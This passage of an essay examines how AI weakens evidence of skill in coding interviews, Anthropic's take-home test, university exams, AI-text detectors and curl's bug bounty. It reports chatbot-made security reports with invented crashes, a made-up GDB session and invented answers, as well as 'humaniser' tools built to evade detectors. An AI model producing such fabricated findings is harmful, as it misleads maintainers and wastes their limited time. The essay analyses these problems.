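Hatch (2026) says in *Ghosts in the Interview Loop and Avoiding AI Taylorism* that in 2025, AI-assisted cheating broke the coding interviews at ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco. ThousandEyes replaced them with take-home tasks meant to test candidates' thinking as well as their output.

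Other companies, including Google, Cisco and McKinsey, had restored some face-to-face interviews by August 2025, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the aim was "to make sure the fundamentals are there". A recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that the share of its clients asking for in-person interviews had risen from 5% to 30% in a year, though one firm's estimate is weak evidence about the whole market. Shibu (2025), in *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews*, adds that Google and McKinsey want at least one in-person meeting with each candidate.

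Meeting in person prevents candidates from using the transparent window or the voice changer, but it is less effective against a substitute. Japan's Ministry of Finance warns that North Korean workers use third parties to attend interviews and even to meet employers face to face, and the FBI has seen paid helpers take drug tests and submit fingerprints. Employers still have to check that the person they interviewed is the one doing the work.

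### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic had trouble telling its applicants' skill from Claude's. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic engineer Hume published in January 2026, describes a test for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates try to reduce the number of clock cycles (the chip's basic steps) that a slow program needs on a simulated chip. They may use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

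The first version gave candidates four hours to find a bug and speed up a program by making the chip do many things at once. The starting program took 147,734 cycles, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify. Hume thought the test predicted job performance well. The top scorer from an early batch soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch, and several of the team's best engineers came straight from university with little other evidence of their skill. These are anecdotes about people Anthropic hired, and Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance.

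By May 2025, more than half of candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all candidates within the four-hour limit. Hume found the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 there, with a new starting program that took 18,532 cycles. Hume also removed the part about using several processor cores, which Claude had already solved, and added new features to the simulated chip. Version 2 relied more on clever insights and less on debugging and writing a lot of code. It lasted two hours instead of four, mainly because the longer test was hard to schedule and was delaying hiring by weeks.

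Version 2 worked for several months, until Hume tried it on Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped at an apparent limit of the chip's memory, where most people also stop. Once Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick. After two hours it had matched the best human score, which came from a candidate who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

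| Attempt, on a scale comparable to version 2 | Clock cycles (fewer is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting program for version 2 | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computing | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computing | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours with an improved setup | 1,363 |

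The test stopped separating candidates because they could submit the AI's program whenever it was faster than their own. Suppose four people could reach 6,000, 4,000, 2,500 and 1,790 cycles on their own. If the AI reaches 3,000, they submit 3,000, 3,000, 2,500 and 1,790, so the employer can no longer rank the weaker two but can still find the best. This was roughly the situation with Opus 4. If the AI reaches 1,790, all four submit 1,790.

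Here, unlike in the measurement model with a fixed weight for AI, a better AI weakens the link between skill and performance, because each improvement gives more people a reason to hand over the whole task.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume rejected this partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because people still mattered in the real job and should be able to show that while using AI. Others suggested passing only those who did much better than Claude alone. Hume feared that the best strategy would then be to sit back and watch Claude work, because people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, while Claude was already optimising.

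Hume first tried a different realistic problem, based on difficult work at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 solved that too when given more time to think, probably because many engineers had written about similar problems. The third version that candidates received therefore uses strange puzzles, in which they write the shortest possible program with a tiny set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues confirmed that people could still beat it on the full set of puzzles. Early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work, though Hume again gives no figures.

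Hume regretted that the puzzles look less like the job. They also distinguish between candidates only as long as the puzzles are unfamiliar to models, and Hume wondered how long that would be.

### Supervision, harder tasks or trial work

Employers can measure a candidate's unaided skill by banning AI and watching the candidate work. Whether this measurement is useful depends on the job. Mahmoud and colleagues found that AI use was nearly universal at their respondents' companies, so few new engineers will work without it. But the respondents also valued the ability to judge AI's output critically, and someone who cannot program will struggle to notice when the AI's code is wrong.

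Supervised interviews also test how well people cope with being watched. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites experiments in which being watched while coding raised stress and lowered performance. Some good programmers will fail for that reason. Interviewing at the employer's office also adds a day of travel for many applicants.

Romaniuk asked 911 engineers and managers to rate technical interviews from four periods. They put the typical process at 1.3 hours of live interviews over 2.5 rounds for 2005–2010, and 5.5 hours over 4.6 rounds for 2023–2026. Their rating of the burden rose from 2.8 to 8.1 out of 10. The respondents were volunteers from Reddit and LinkedIn answering from memory, and they did not have to show that they had been interviewed in every period. If their memories are roughly right, AI is not the main reason interviews take so long, because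 the typical process already took 5.5 hours in 2018–2022.

Supervising a test does not control how candidates prepare for it. *From AI-Free Gates to AI-First Work* (2026) found that engineering students in India used AI to prepare for exams that rewarded rehearsed answers. Some also reported job interviews full of algorithm puzzles that they never expected to need at work. The study argues that harder screens of this kind demand more of applicants without showing employers more about how well they would do the job. This seems right, but rehearsed answers are an old problem, and a candidate who has learned them does at least know them. The mismatch between interviews and real work is also not clearly growing everywhere. Romaniuk's respondents rated it lower for 2023–2026 (3.1 out of 5) than for 2018–2022 (3.7).

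An employer who allows AI and sets a harder task measures assisted performance, specifically what the candidate adds to the AI. On puzzles the model cannot solve, this may come close to measuring unaided skill, since the candidate has to do most of the reasoning. The employer doesn't have to police AI use, but has to replace the task whenever a new model can solve it.

Applicants who do a take-home task avoid travel and being watched, but they give up an evening without pay, and those with the best AI subscription may have an advantage. Many will choose not to do it. In *Better Together* (2025), an experiment with interviews conducted by an AI, only about a quarter of invited applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute session. The employer also cannot see who is doing the task, so it offers no protection against applicants who pay someone else to do it.

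Trial work measures how well applicants do the actual job with AI, and it does not need redesigning when models improve, because the job changes with them. It is a burden on applicants, though. A freelancer can do the first tenth of a small project for pay, but someone with a full-time job can hardly spend two weeks at another company, and if the trial is unpaid, the employer gets free labour.

Romaniuk proposes a compromise in which candidates use their normal tools on a short task from the team's backlog. The employer stops interviewing once it has enough evidence to decide. Nobody has yet tested whether this picks better engineers. Older research ranked such work samples among the best predictors of job performance, though later corrections changed those estimates substantially.

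Even a long trial can fail to reveal who is doing the work or where the data goes. Some of the North Korean workers actually did the job, and their employers were apparently satisfied with the output without knowing either of these things. The FBI therefore advises companies to keep checking identity throughout employment and to combine many weak signs, such as remote-control software on a work laptop or frequent changes of bank account. It also warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of harming legitimate employees and filtering out qualified applicants, because much of what these workers do looks like ordinary remote work.

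## University exams, coursework and tests taken without AI

Employers who trust neither cover letters nor video interviews can still look at an applicant's degree, but students earn degrees partly through unsupervised essays, homework and take-home exams. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites 2025 survey figures showing that 92% of UK undergraduates were using generative AI and 88% had used it in preparing assessed work. Such use ranges from looking up a definition to submitting a chatbot's essay, so the figures alone don't show much about what grades still measure.

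### The University of Reading experiment

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. The researchers secretly submitted answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, to their own department's exams through 33 fake student accounts. The exams belonged to five modules from all three years of a psychology degree. Students took them at home and were allowed to use books and the internet but not AI. Three modules asked for four short answers within two and a half hours, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. In total, there were 63 AI scripts and 1,134 from real students.

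The researchers used one standard prompt for each type of exam. They deleted reference lists and joined the parts of longer essays, but made no other edits and discarded no answers. The markers did not know about the experiment, but nearly all knew that students might use ChatGPT. They had guidance to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, strayed from the module's content or cited sources that did not fit. The exam systems had no built-in AI detector, though some markers ran suspicious answers through online detectors.

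A script counted as detected if a marker flagged it for any kind of poor academic practice or misconduct, even without mentioning AI. Markers flagged four of the 63 scripts, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of the four, and if only those two count as detected, 97% went undetected. All four were short-answer scripts, and none of the 17 essays was flagged, although the essay system compared each one with a large database of existing text.

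Scarfe and colleagues do not report how many real scripts the markers flagged. If the markers also flagged about 6% of those, they could not tell GPT-4's scripts from students' at all.

The AI scripts scored about half a degree class higher than real ones on average, or roughly five percentage points. Only 16% of real scripts beat the median AI script in the same module. (These comparisons leave out the four flagged scripts.) The researchers also drew random groups of real scripts, each as large as the module's AI group, and compared the medians. The AI group's median was higher almost every time in the four first- and second-year modules, but only 19% of the time in the final-year module. The study's overall figure of 83.4% is roughly the average of the five modules, so the final-year module counts as much as the others despite having only three AI scripts. Three essays are too few to tell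 whether GPT-4 struggled with more abstract questions, as Scarfe and colleagues suggest it may have.

Scarfe and colleagues think that 6% overestimates how often markers catch cheating, because a real student who cheats would probably edit the AI's text. This is plausible for students who know the subject well enough to remove passages that look odd, but others might make the answer worse or leave in a giveaway that the researchers would have noticed. The experiment included no edited scripts, so it didn't measure how often students who edit are caught or what grades they get. It also cannot show how many of the 1,134 real scripts contained AI text, so some of the "student" grades in the comparison may have been earned with AI help.

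### Newer models and suspicious readers

Mathematicians at University College London made a cleaner comparison of AI and student grades. In *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025) had a ChatGPT model from March 2025 answer the eight first-year exams of a mathematics degree. They copied its answers by hand onto 40 scripts and mixed them with the students' scripts for marking. The students had taken the exams under supervision and without notes, so their marks reflected unaided skill.

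The model averaged 71.1 out of 100, just inside the range for a first-class degree, and the 128 students averaged 69.1. Chance could easily explain the difference. The model did best in multivariable calculus, with 86.2 against the students' 63.7, and worst in integration, with 53.8 against 66.8. It lost marks there for using results that students don't learn until their third year. Walker and colleagues call the model's scores a crude lower bound, because they gave it no lecture notes and hardly any instructions. They did not test whether markers who were looking for AI scripts would have noticed them.

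The spread of the marks matters more here than the average. The standard deviation of the overall marks was 15.1 points for the students and 1.5 for the model. If all 128 students had handed in the model's answers, they would have received nearly the same mark despite very different levels of skill, and most of the remaining differences would have been due to luck.

People do somewhat better than the Reading markers when someone asks them to look for AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI, and asked how likely each was to be AI's work. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. About a third of the essays that they thought came from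 AI were probably human. (The study took the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial detector, as the truth.)

The essays came from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, yet in 2025 GPTZero classified at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written. Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in 2023 and 2024, the typical applicant with AI-written essays was about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant without them, although the programme did not screen essays for AI. Isley and colleagues could not rule out that other differences between the two groups caused this gap. In their experiment, officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after allowing for the essays' measured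 quality, which may explain the gap. Readers who mark essays down on suspicion will also penalise some people who wrote their own.

### Grades in one class and across a university

In the best-known classroom case of 2026, students' scores on a take-home midterm at Brown University had almost no correlation with their scores on the supervised final. The welfare economics course usually attracted about 30 students, but enrolment reached 86 after the professor announced a take-home midterm. He made the exam harder than his earlier midterms, which had averaged between 65 and 80, but the class averaged 96. Many students proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when he gave it the question. After he announced that he would supervise the final, 27 students dropped the course or did not take the exam. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the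 final.

The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes in which the final was harder, the students were more nervous and the take-home format was more generous. The simulated scores almost never resembled the real ones when both exams measured the same proficiency. This suggests that the real exams did not measure the same proficiency, but the scores cannot show which students cheated.

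Data from a whole university look much less alarming. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest between 2016 and 2025. They used course syllabi to calculate how much of each course's grade depended on work students could do unobserved. If students were replacing their own effort with AI, grades should have risen more in courses that relied heavily on such work.

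They found no robust sign of this and could rule out an average effect above 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from B− to B. Students' pre-university test scores also predicted their grades in the vulnerable courses about as well as they had before ChatGPT.

Two other studies did find grade inflation. At an Israeli university, Hausman and colleagues estimated that grades rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses graded mainly on take-home work. At a public university in Texas, Chirikov found a rise of 0.12 grade points for a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks, compared with one that had none. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that most of these estimates are statistically compatible with their own. All three studies suggest small effects, and the researchers disagree mainly about whether effects that small matter.

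The stable link with earlier test scores is the best evidence against widespread decoupling. But it comes from an exploratory check, and a course grade combines homework with exams that AI cannot take. The syllabus archive also leaves out some of the largest programmes, including computer science and business. The Midwestern data end in autumn 2025, so they may miss the steepest rise in AI use. At Purdue University, where *Argus* scored programming homework for signs of AI, the average score rose from 1.8 in spring 2024 to 4.2 in spring 2025 and 11.9 in spring 2026.

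### Why detection software cannot restore the proxy

Early AI-text detectors were far too unreliable to let universities keep setting essays and punish the students who cheated. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written text. In a 2023 study cited by Topaz and Bahl, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test.

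Current detectors are much better at recognising unedited AI text. In a check reported in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and all 200 texts by newer models, such as GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best general-purpose models now match specialised detectors and almost never flag human writing as AI-generated.

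AI editing is harder to handle. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of academic articles, 306 of them published between 2013 and 2015, long before ChatGPT. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these 306. When the researchers had an AI model improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When they ran AI-written versions of all the abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, both detectors flagged fewer than 4%.

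A student who has AI polish their own essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. However, Karr and colleagues tested abstracts rather than student essays, and their polishing went beyond correcting grammar. They also did not check whether the humanised text still made sense, so a disguised essay might escape the detector but still get a poor mark.

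A small error rate can also lead to many false accusations. In 2023 Turnitin, a company whose software universities use to collect and grade essays, claimed that its detector caught 97% of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. It later admitted that false alarms were more common when the detector found only a little AI text in a document. Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. For the last row, suppose it also catches 4% of humanised essays, about the best that Karr and colleagues observed with other detectors.

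| AI-written essays | Share caught | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% | 970 | 90 | 8% |
| 200 | 97% | 194 | 98 | 34% |
| 1,000, all humanised | 4% | 40 | 90 | 69% |

In the first row, the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 honest essays, and those 90 essays make up 8% of the 1,060 flags. The detector is equally accurate in the second row, but a flag there is far weaker evidence because fewer students cheat. An honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a detector that wrongly flags one essay because of the student's style may flag that student's other essays too.

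With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the first row would have only 9 false flags, less than 1% of the total. Today's best detectors may be that accurate, but it is hard to be sure from the tests so far. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 306.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would only partly restore coursework as evidence of a student's skill. With a ban, it would make students write their own sentences, but they could still get the argument, structure and sources from a chatbot.

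Records of how a student worked are more informative. At Purdue, the course server saves a copy of each student's program whenever they test it, so staff could see thirty lines appear within two minutes, or suspicious features vanish just before the deadline. Staff reviewed the students whom Argus ranked highest, gave them the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases, and judged that 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm had used AI. These students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. Students caught on a single assignment averaged 69.4%, and those caught on eight or more averaged 54.4%.

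So the record of the work roughly predicted unaided skill. But a university can hardly start misconduct cases against almost half a class every term, and students who know about the record could paste in smaller pieces.

### Supervised exams and open AI policies

Some universities have changed how they assess students instead of trying to catch them using AI. At Princeton, the number of scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026, according to figures cited by Topaz and Bahl. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that an MIT committee recommended supervised exams, oral exams and portfolios built over a semester. The committee also suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment prohibits it.

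At the Midwestern university, instructors began returning to supervised work as the pandemic receded, before ChatGPT was released. The typical course still relies more on unsupervised work than it did before the pandemic. ChatGPT may have sped up the return, but we cannot tell from the syllabi by how much.

Requiring students to write homework by hand does not seem to help. They can copy out a chatbot's solution in a few minutes. Wang and colleagues compared two business calculus classes that did the same homework problems, one online and the other on paper. The online class averaged 98.5 on the homework and 73.4 on the supervised final, while the paper class averaged 96.6 and 75.7. The final may have been harder than the homework, so the drop is weak evidence of AI use, but working on paper did not make it noticeably smaller.

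Supervision clearly changes scores, though the best measurements predate ChatGPT. In a study of 648 students that Topaz and Bahl cite, average exam scores were 13.5 percentage points lower under webcam supervision in one online course and 18.6 points lower in another, compared with earlier unsupervised classes. The study's explanation was less cheating, but being recorded may also have made students nervous. Across many studies, test anxiety correlates at about −0.24 with university students' achievement scores. A supervised exam thus keeps AI's help out of the score but may add error from anxiety. It is also harder to attend for students who have certain mental health conditions or care for others, which is one reason universities liked take-home exams.

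*Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a computing course that allows AI on assignments and follows them with written quizzes in class. Students who reported more AI use did not score noticeably better or worse on the assignments or the quizzes. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that heavy users could still answer questions about their own assignments. But the students reported their own AI use, and the study had no comparison class, so it cannot show whether the quizzes improved learning.

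### Predicting unaided skill from work done with AI

Teachers who allow AI on homework may still hope that the homework shows which students will do well alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* tested a version of this in an online experiment with 124 adults. In each puzzle, participants used five clues to put six objects in the right order. They first worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes with or without access to help, then alone again.

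The researchers randomly assigned 42 people to work without AI, 43 to work with AI and lose 0.1 points per request for help, and 39 to work with AI and lose 0.18 points per request. Participants earned a point for each correct puzzle. The "AI" was a simulation that always revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. The researchers measured performance as the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

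They then predicted everyone's performance in the last phase from their performance in the middle one. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used AI and 0.15 too low for people who had not. The errors in this kind of regression cancel out across the whole sample, so overestimating one group means underestimating the other. The gap of 0.37 between the groups is therefore more informative than either error alone. It is about a tenth of typical performance in the last phase (3.42 for AI users and 3.86 for the others).

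People chose whether to ask for help, and 33 of the 82 with access never did. The users may have been slower learners to begin with. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, but the results are less certain:

| | No AI | Expensive AI | Cheap AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Improvement from first to last phase (objects per minute) | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

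The three groups' improvements are in the order expected if AI use hampers learning, but the difference between no AI and cheap AI passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, at the 10% level). All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase, and the cheap-AI group was slower. The share of time people spent thinking before asking the AI predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not, and a teacher who sees only the finished puzzle has neither measure.

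Stronger causal evidence comes from a high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, described in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface did 48% better on practice problems but then 17% worse on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions also raised practice grades, but without the drop in exam scores. So if some students in a class ask AI for hints and others ask for solutions, good homework could be followed by either normal or poor exam results.

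*When the Scaffold Stays On* calls these two ways of using AI the complement mode, in which the learner keeps practising and AI explains or checks, and the substitute mode, in which AI does the practice. The study looks for them in the records of 10,419 people who trained on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. The records do not show who used AI, so the study relies on a pattern that AI use would plausibly produce: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure.

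Some of these programmers also appear on the rosters of two international contests, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school pupils. Both have qualifying rounds and supervised finals without AI. Among 5,283 programmers not on the rosters, those whose AI-like pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained 18 fewer Codeforces rating points after ChatGPT's release, a small difference given the average gain of about 300. Among 1,407 programmers on the rosters, there was no clear relationship between the pattern and rating gains.

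Among people who had started competing after AI coding tools arrived, a larger shift towards the AI-like pattern was associated with more problems solved by their team at the ICPC finals. Each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems, relative to the trend among contestants from before the AI era. Teams in this group solved 4.8 problems on average. The result is based on 67 people.

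The study's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI filter out people who let AI do their practice for them, leaving those who use it to practise better. This would explain why the same pattern accompanies slower progress on the open website but better results in the finals. The explanation fits the data, but the evidence for each part is weak. The difference between the two Codeforces groups is barely significant (p = 0.048) and depends partly on who remained active on the site. The shift towards the AI-like pattern does not closely match the release dates of AI tools, and it is largest on fairly hard problems, where AI should have helped least. Some of the shift may reflect changes in how people train that have nothing to do with AI.

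If the explanation is right, a practice record is hard to interpret without knowing whether the person has passed a test without AI. An evaluator who has that test result already knows most of what they wanted to find out. The record might still help a coach tell which of two qualified students is improving faster.

### The case for grading assisted performance

All of this matters less if unaided skill is the wrong thing to grade. Graduates will have AI at work, just as they have calculators and search engines, and few jobs require writing an essay from memory. Scarfe and colleagues conclude that an authentic assessment "will be one in which AI is used", though many would take their experiment as an argument for supervised exams. On this view, a student who gets excellent work out of GPT-4 has shown the ability that employers will pay for, and banning AI makes an exam a worse measure of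 how well students will perform at work.

This is a good argument for many courses. It is also better to openly allow AI than to ban it and reward students who ignore the ban.

However, an assisted grade is useful only if students add something to the AI's work. At University College London, the model's overall marks barely varied. An assignment that the model can do alone therefore mostly measures the model, and an employer can't tell from the grade which graduate uses AI best. Universities would need tasks too hard for current models, and would have to keep replacing them, as Anthropic did with its take-home test for engineers. This is much harder in the first year of a degree, because beginners have to learn things that AI already does well.

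Unaided skill can also matter when AI is available, because someone has to notice its mistakes. In an experiment cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without it. Today's models fail on fewer tasks, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for a beginner to spot. Doctors also need unaided skill when a hospital's AI system is down. The same paper cites a study of doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share in which they found one fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

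The weight each kind of grade deserves depends on the profession and on how often its AI tools fail or are unavailable. A university could give a supervised mark and an AI-assisted mark for the same course and print both on the transcript. An employer who needs someone to check AI's work could look mainly at the supervised mark, while one who only needs good finished work could look at the assisted mark. Students would have more assessments to sit, and staff would have more to mark.

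## Bug reports to the curl project

Universities can watch their students work in person, but software projects get security reports from strangers and often have only an account name and the report itself to judge by. The curl project has documented this in detail. Curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. In *The pressure*, Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion.

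A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a vulnerability and report it privately, so the project can fix it before attackers learn of it. curl started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a website that hosts such programmes. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report on a talk by Stenberg. In less than seven years, researchers earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

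Triage is the first check of whether an incoming report is real and how serious it is. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg describes how seven experienced maintainers did this at curl. One of them usually replied within an hour. They studied the code, ran any test that came with the report and questioned the reporter. They dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. For a real vulnerability, they wrote a fix and published a warning with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in an international catalogue.

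Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours apiece. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some maintainers had only about three hours a week for curl.

Before AI, maintainers could often tell from the report itself how much of this attention it deserved. To write a detailed one, a reporter had to find the relevant code among well over 100,000 lines, work out how an attacker could reach it and build an example that made curl fail. People who could do that were usually competent, so their reports were more likely to be right. Maintainers could quickly reject reports from opportunists who had only searched the code for suspicious patterns. Of the first 415 reports, 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. The remaining two thirds described neither,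 but Stenberg did not consider them a big problem.

That began to change in late 2023. A user with a decent reputation on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The report was in proper English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times without finding the error. He asked several questions and got invented answers, probably from a chatbot. He closed the report the same afternoon and concluded that a bad report does more damage the better it looks.

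### Invented flaws in 2025

In May 2025, someone reported a "novel exploit" in the way curl handles HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that browsers use to load web pages. The report included instructions for setting up a test, code to demonstrate the attack and output from GDB, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. But the function that supposedly crashed did not exist in curl. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the crash never happened and the GDB session was made up. A person would have to know what a real GDB session looks like to fake one convincingly by hand. Stenberg told his audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

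The share of submissions that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in previous years to below 5% in 2025. Obvious AI reports, which Stenberg calls "AI slop", don't fully explain the drop. They made up about 20% of submissions in the first half of the year, and without them the confirmed share would still have been only about 6% (5/80). Stenberg suspects that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, who hid their use of AI better. He also mentions that earlier researchers may have found the easy flaws.

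Some people used AI very well during the same period. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that the maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. In his talk, he attributed the difference to the quality of the tool and whether the person using it checks the results.

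### Disclosure, bans, shaming and the end of payments

Stenberg first added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Brockmeier writes that this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. They had little reason to be honest, since a "yes" would only make the maintainers more suspicious.

Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough to stop the reports. It probably has little effect on someone with a throwaway account, or on the many reporters who sincerely believed they were helping. New reporters also kept arriving who had not seen what happened to earlier ones.

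On 31 January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (12 February 2026) that submissions had fallen, though some slop had already reached the new inbox. He could not tell whether people had lost interest or just hadn't found the new address. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not resume payments.

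### Real flaws in large numbers

The reports that arrived from March onwards were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says the slop had stopped being a problem and the confirmed rate had returned to 15–16%. More of the other reports also described real bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI, and submissions came in at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double the rate of previous years. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

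Curl had stopped paying for bug reports a month earlier, but losing the reward would not help anyone find more real flaws, so better tools are the obvious explanation for the good reports. In an informal poll on social media, developers from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

Ending payments may still have helped get rid of the bad reports. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes companies that paid for reports and received so many fabricated ones that some suspended their programmes. But someone in Stenberg's audience worked on a project that had never paid for reports and had still seen them increase by 600%. The curl figures don't show how much each change contributed, because the payments ended and the tools improved within weeks of each other.

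### Reading four times as much

The confirmed rate is the same as before the slop, but the maintainers have far more work. The table uses rough numbers and starts from 100 reports in a period before 2025.

| | Before 2025 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Vulnerabilities to fix and announce | 15 | 10 | 60 |
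| Reports read per vulnerability | 7 | 20 | 7 |
| Reports that are not vulnerabilities | 85 | 190 | 340 |

In 2025, the team read 20 reports for every real vulnerability. It now reads about 7 again, but the total number of reports has quadrupled, and the team has six times as many vulnerabilities to fix as in 2025. It also handles more reports that are not vulnerabilities than it did when slop reports peaked, though many of these now describe bugs worth fixing. The table probably understates the increase in work, because Stenberg says in his slides that better reports take longer to assess.

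Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. The slides quote an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking them all, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

By May 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day. To recover, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called possibly their best decision in a long while. Reports surged again in the autumn, with about ten a day arriving for several days in a row, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026.

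The number of published vulnerabilities has also grown. In May the project estimated that it might publish 55 for the year. *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026 reports that it had already published 45 by mid-September, and the issue of 16 October adds 24 from a single release. One of those 24 was only the third high-severity flaw since 2021. According to the issue of 5 December, another 19 were waiting for the next release. They would bring the total to 88.

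Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explains that the maintainers were close to their limit and hoped more people would help assess and fix these flaws. Attackers get a little more time to exploit them, which he accepts because they are minor.

The team has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 findings at once. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities (11%), classified 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4. The change recommended in one rejected finding would have created the vulnerability that the finding described. *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 later reported eight new submissions in a week, none of them confirmed.

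These rates are lower than in spring, but they don't show that reports got worse. Many recent findings involve odd combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, and the team now more often calls such a problem "just a bug". The confirmed rate therefore also depends on how the maintainers classify such problems.

### What a good report shows about the reporter

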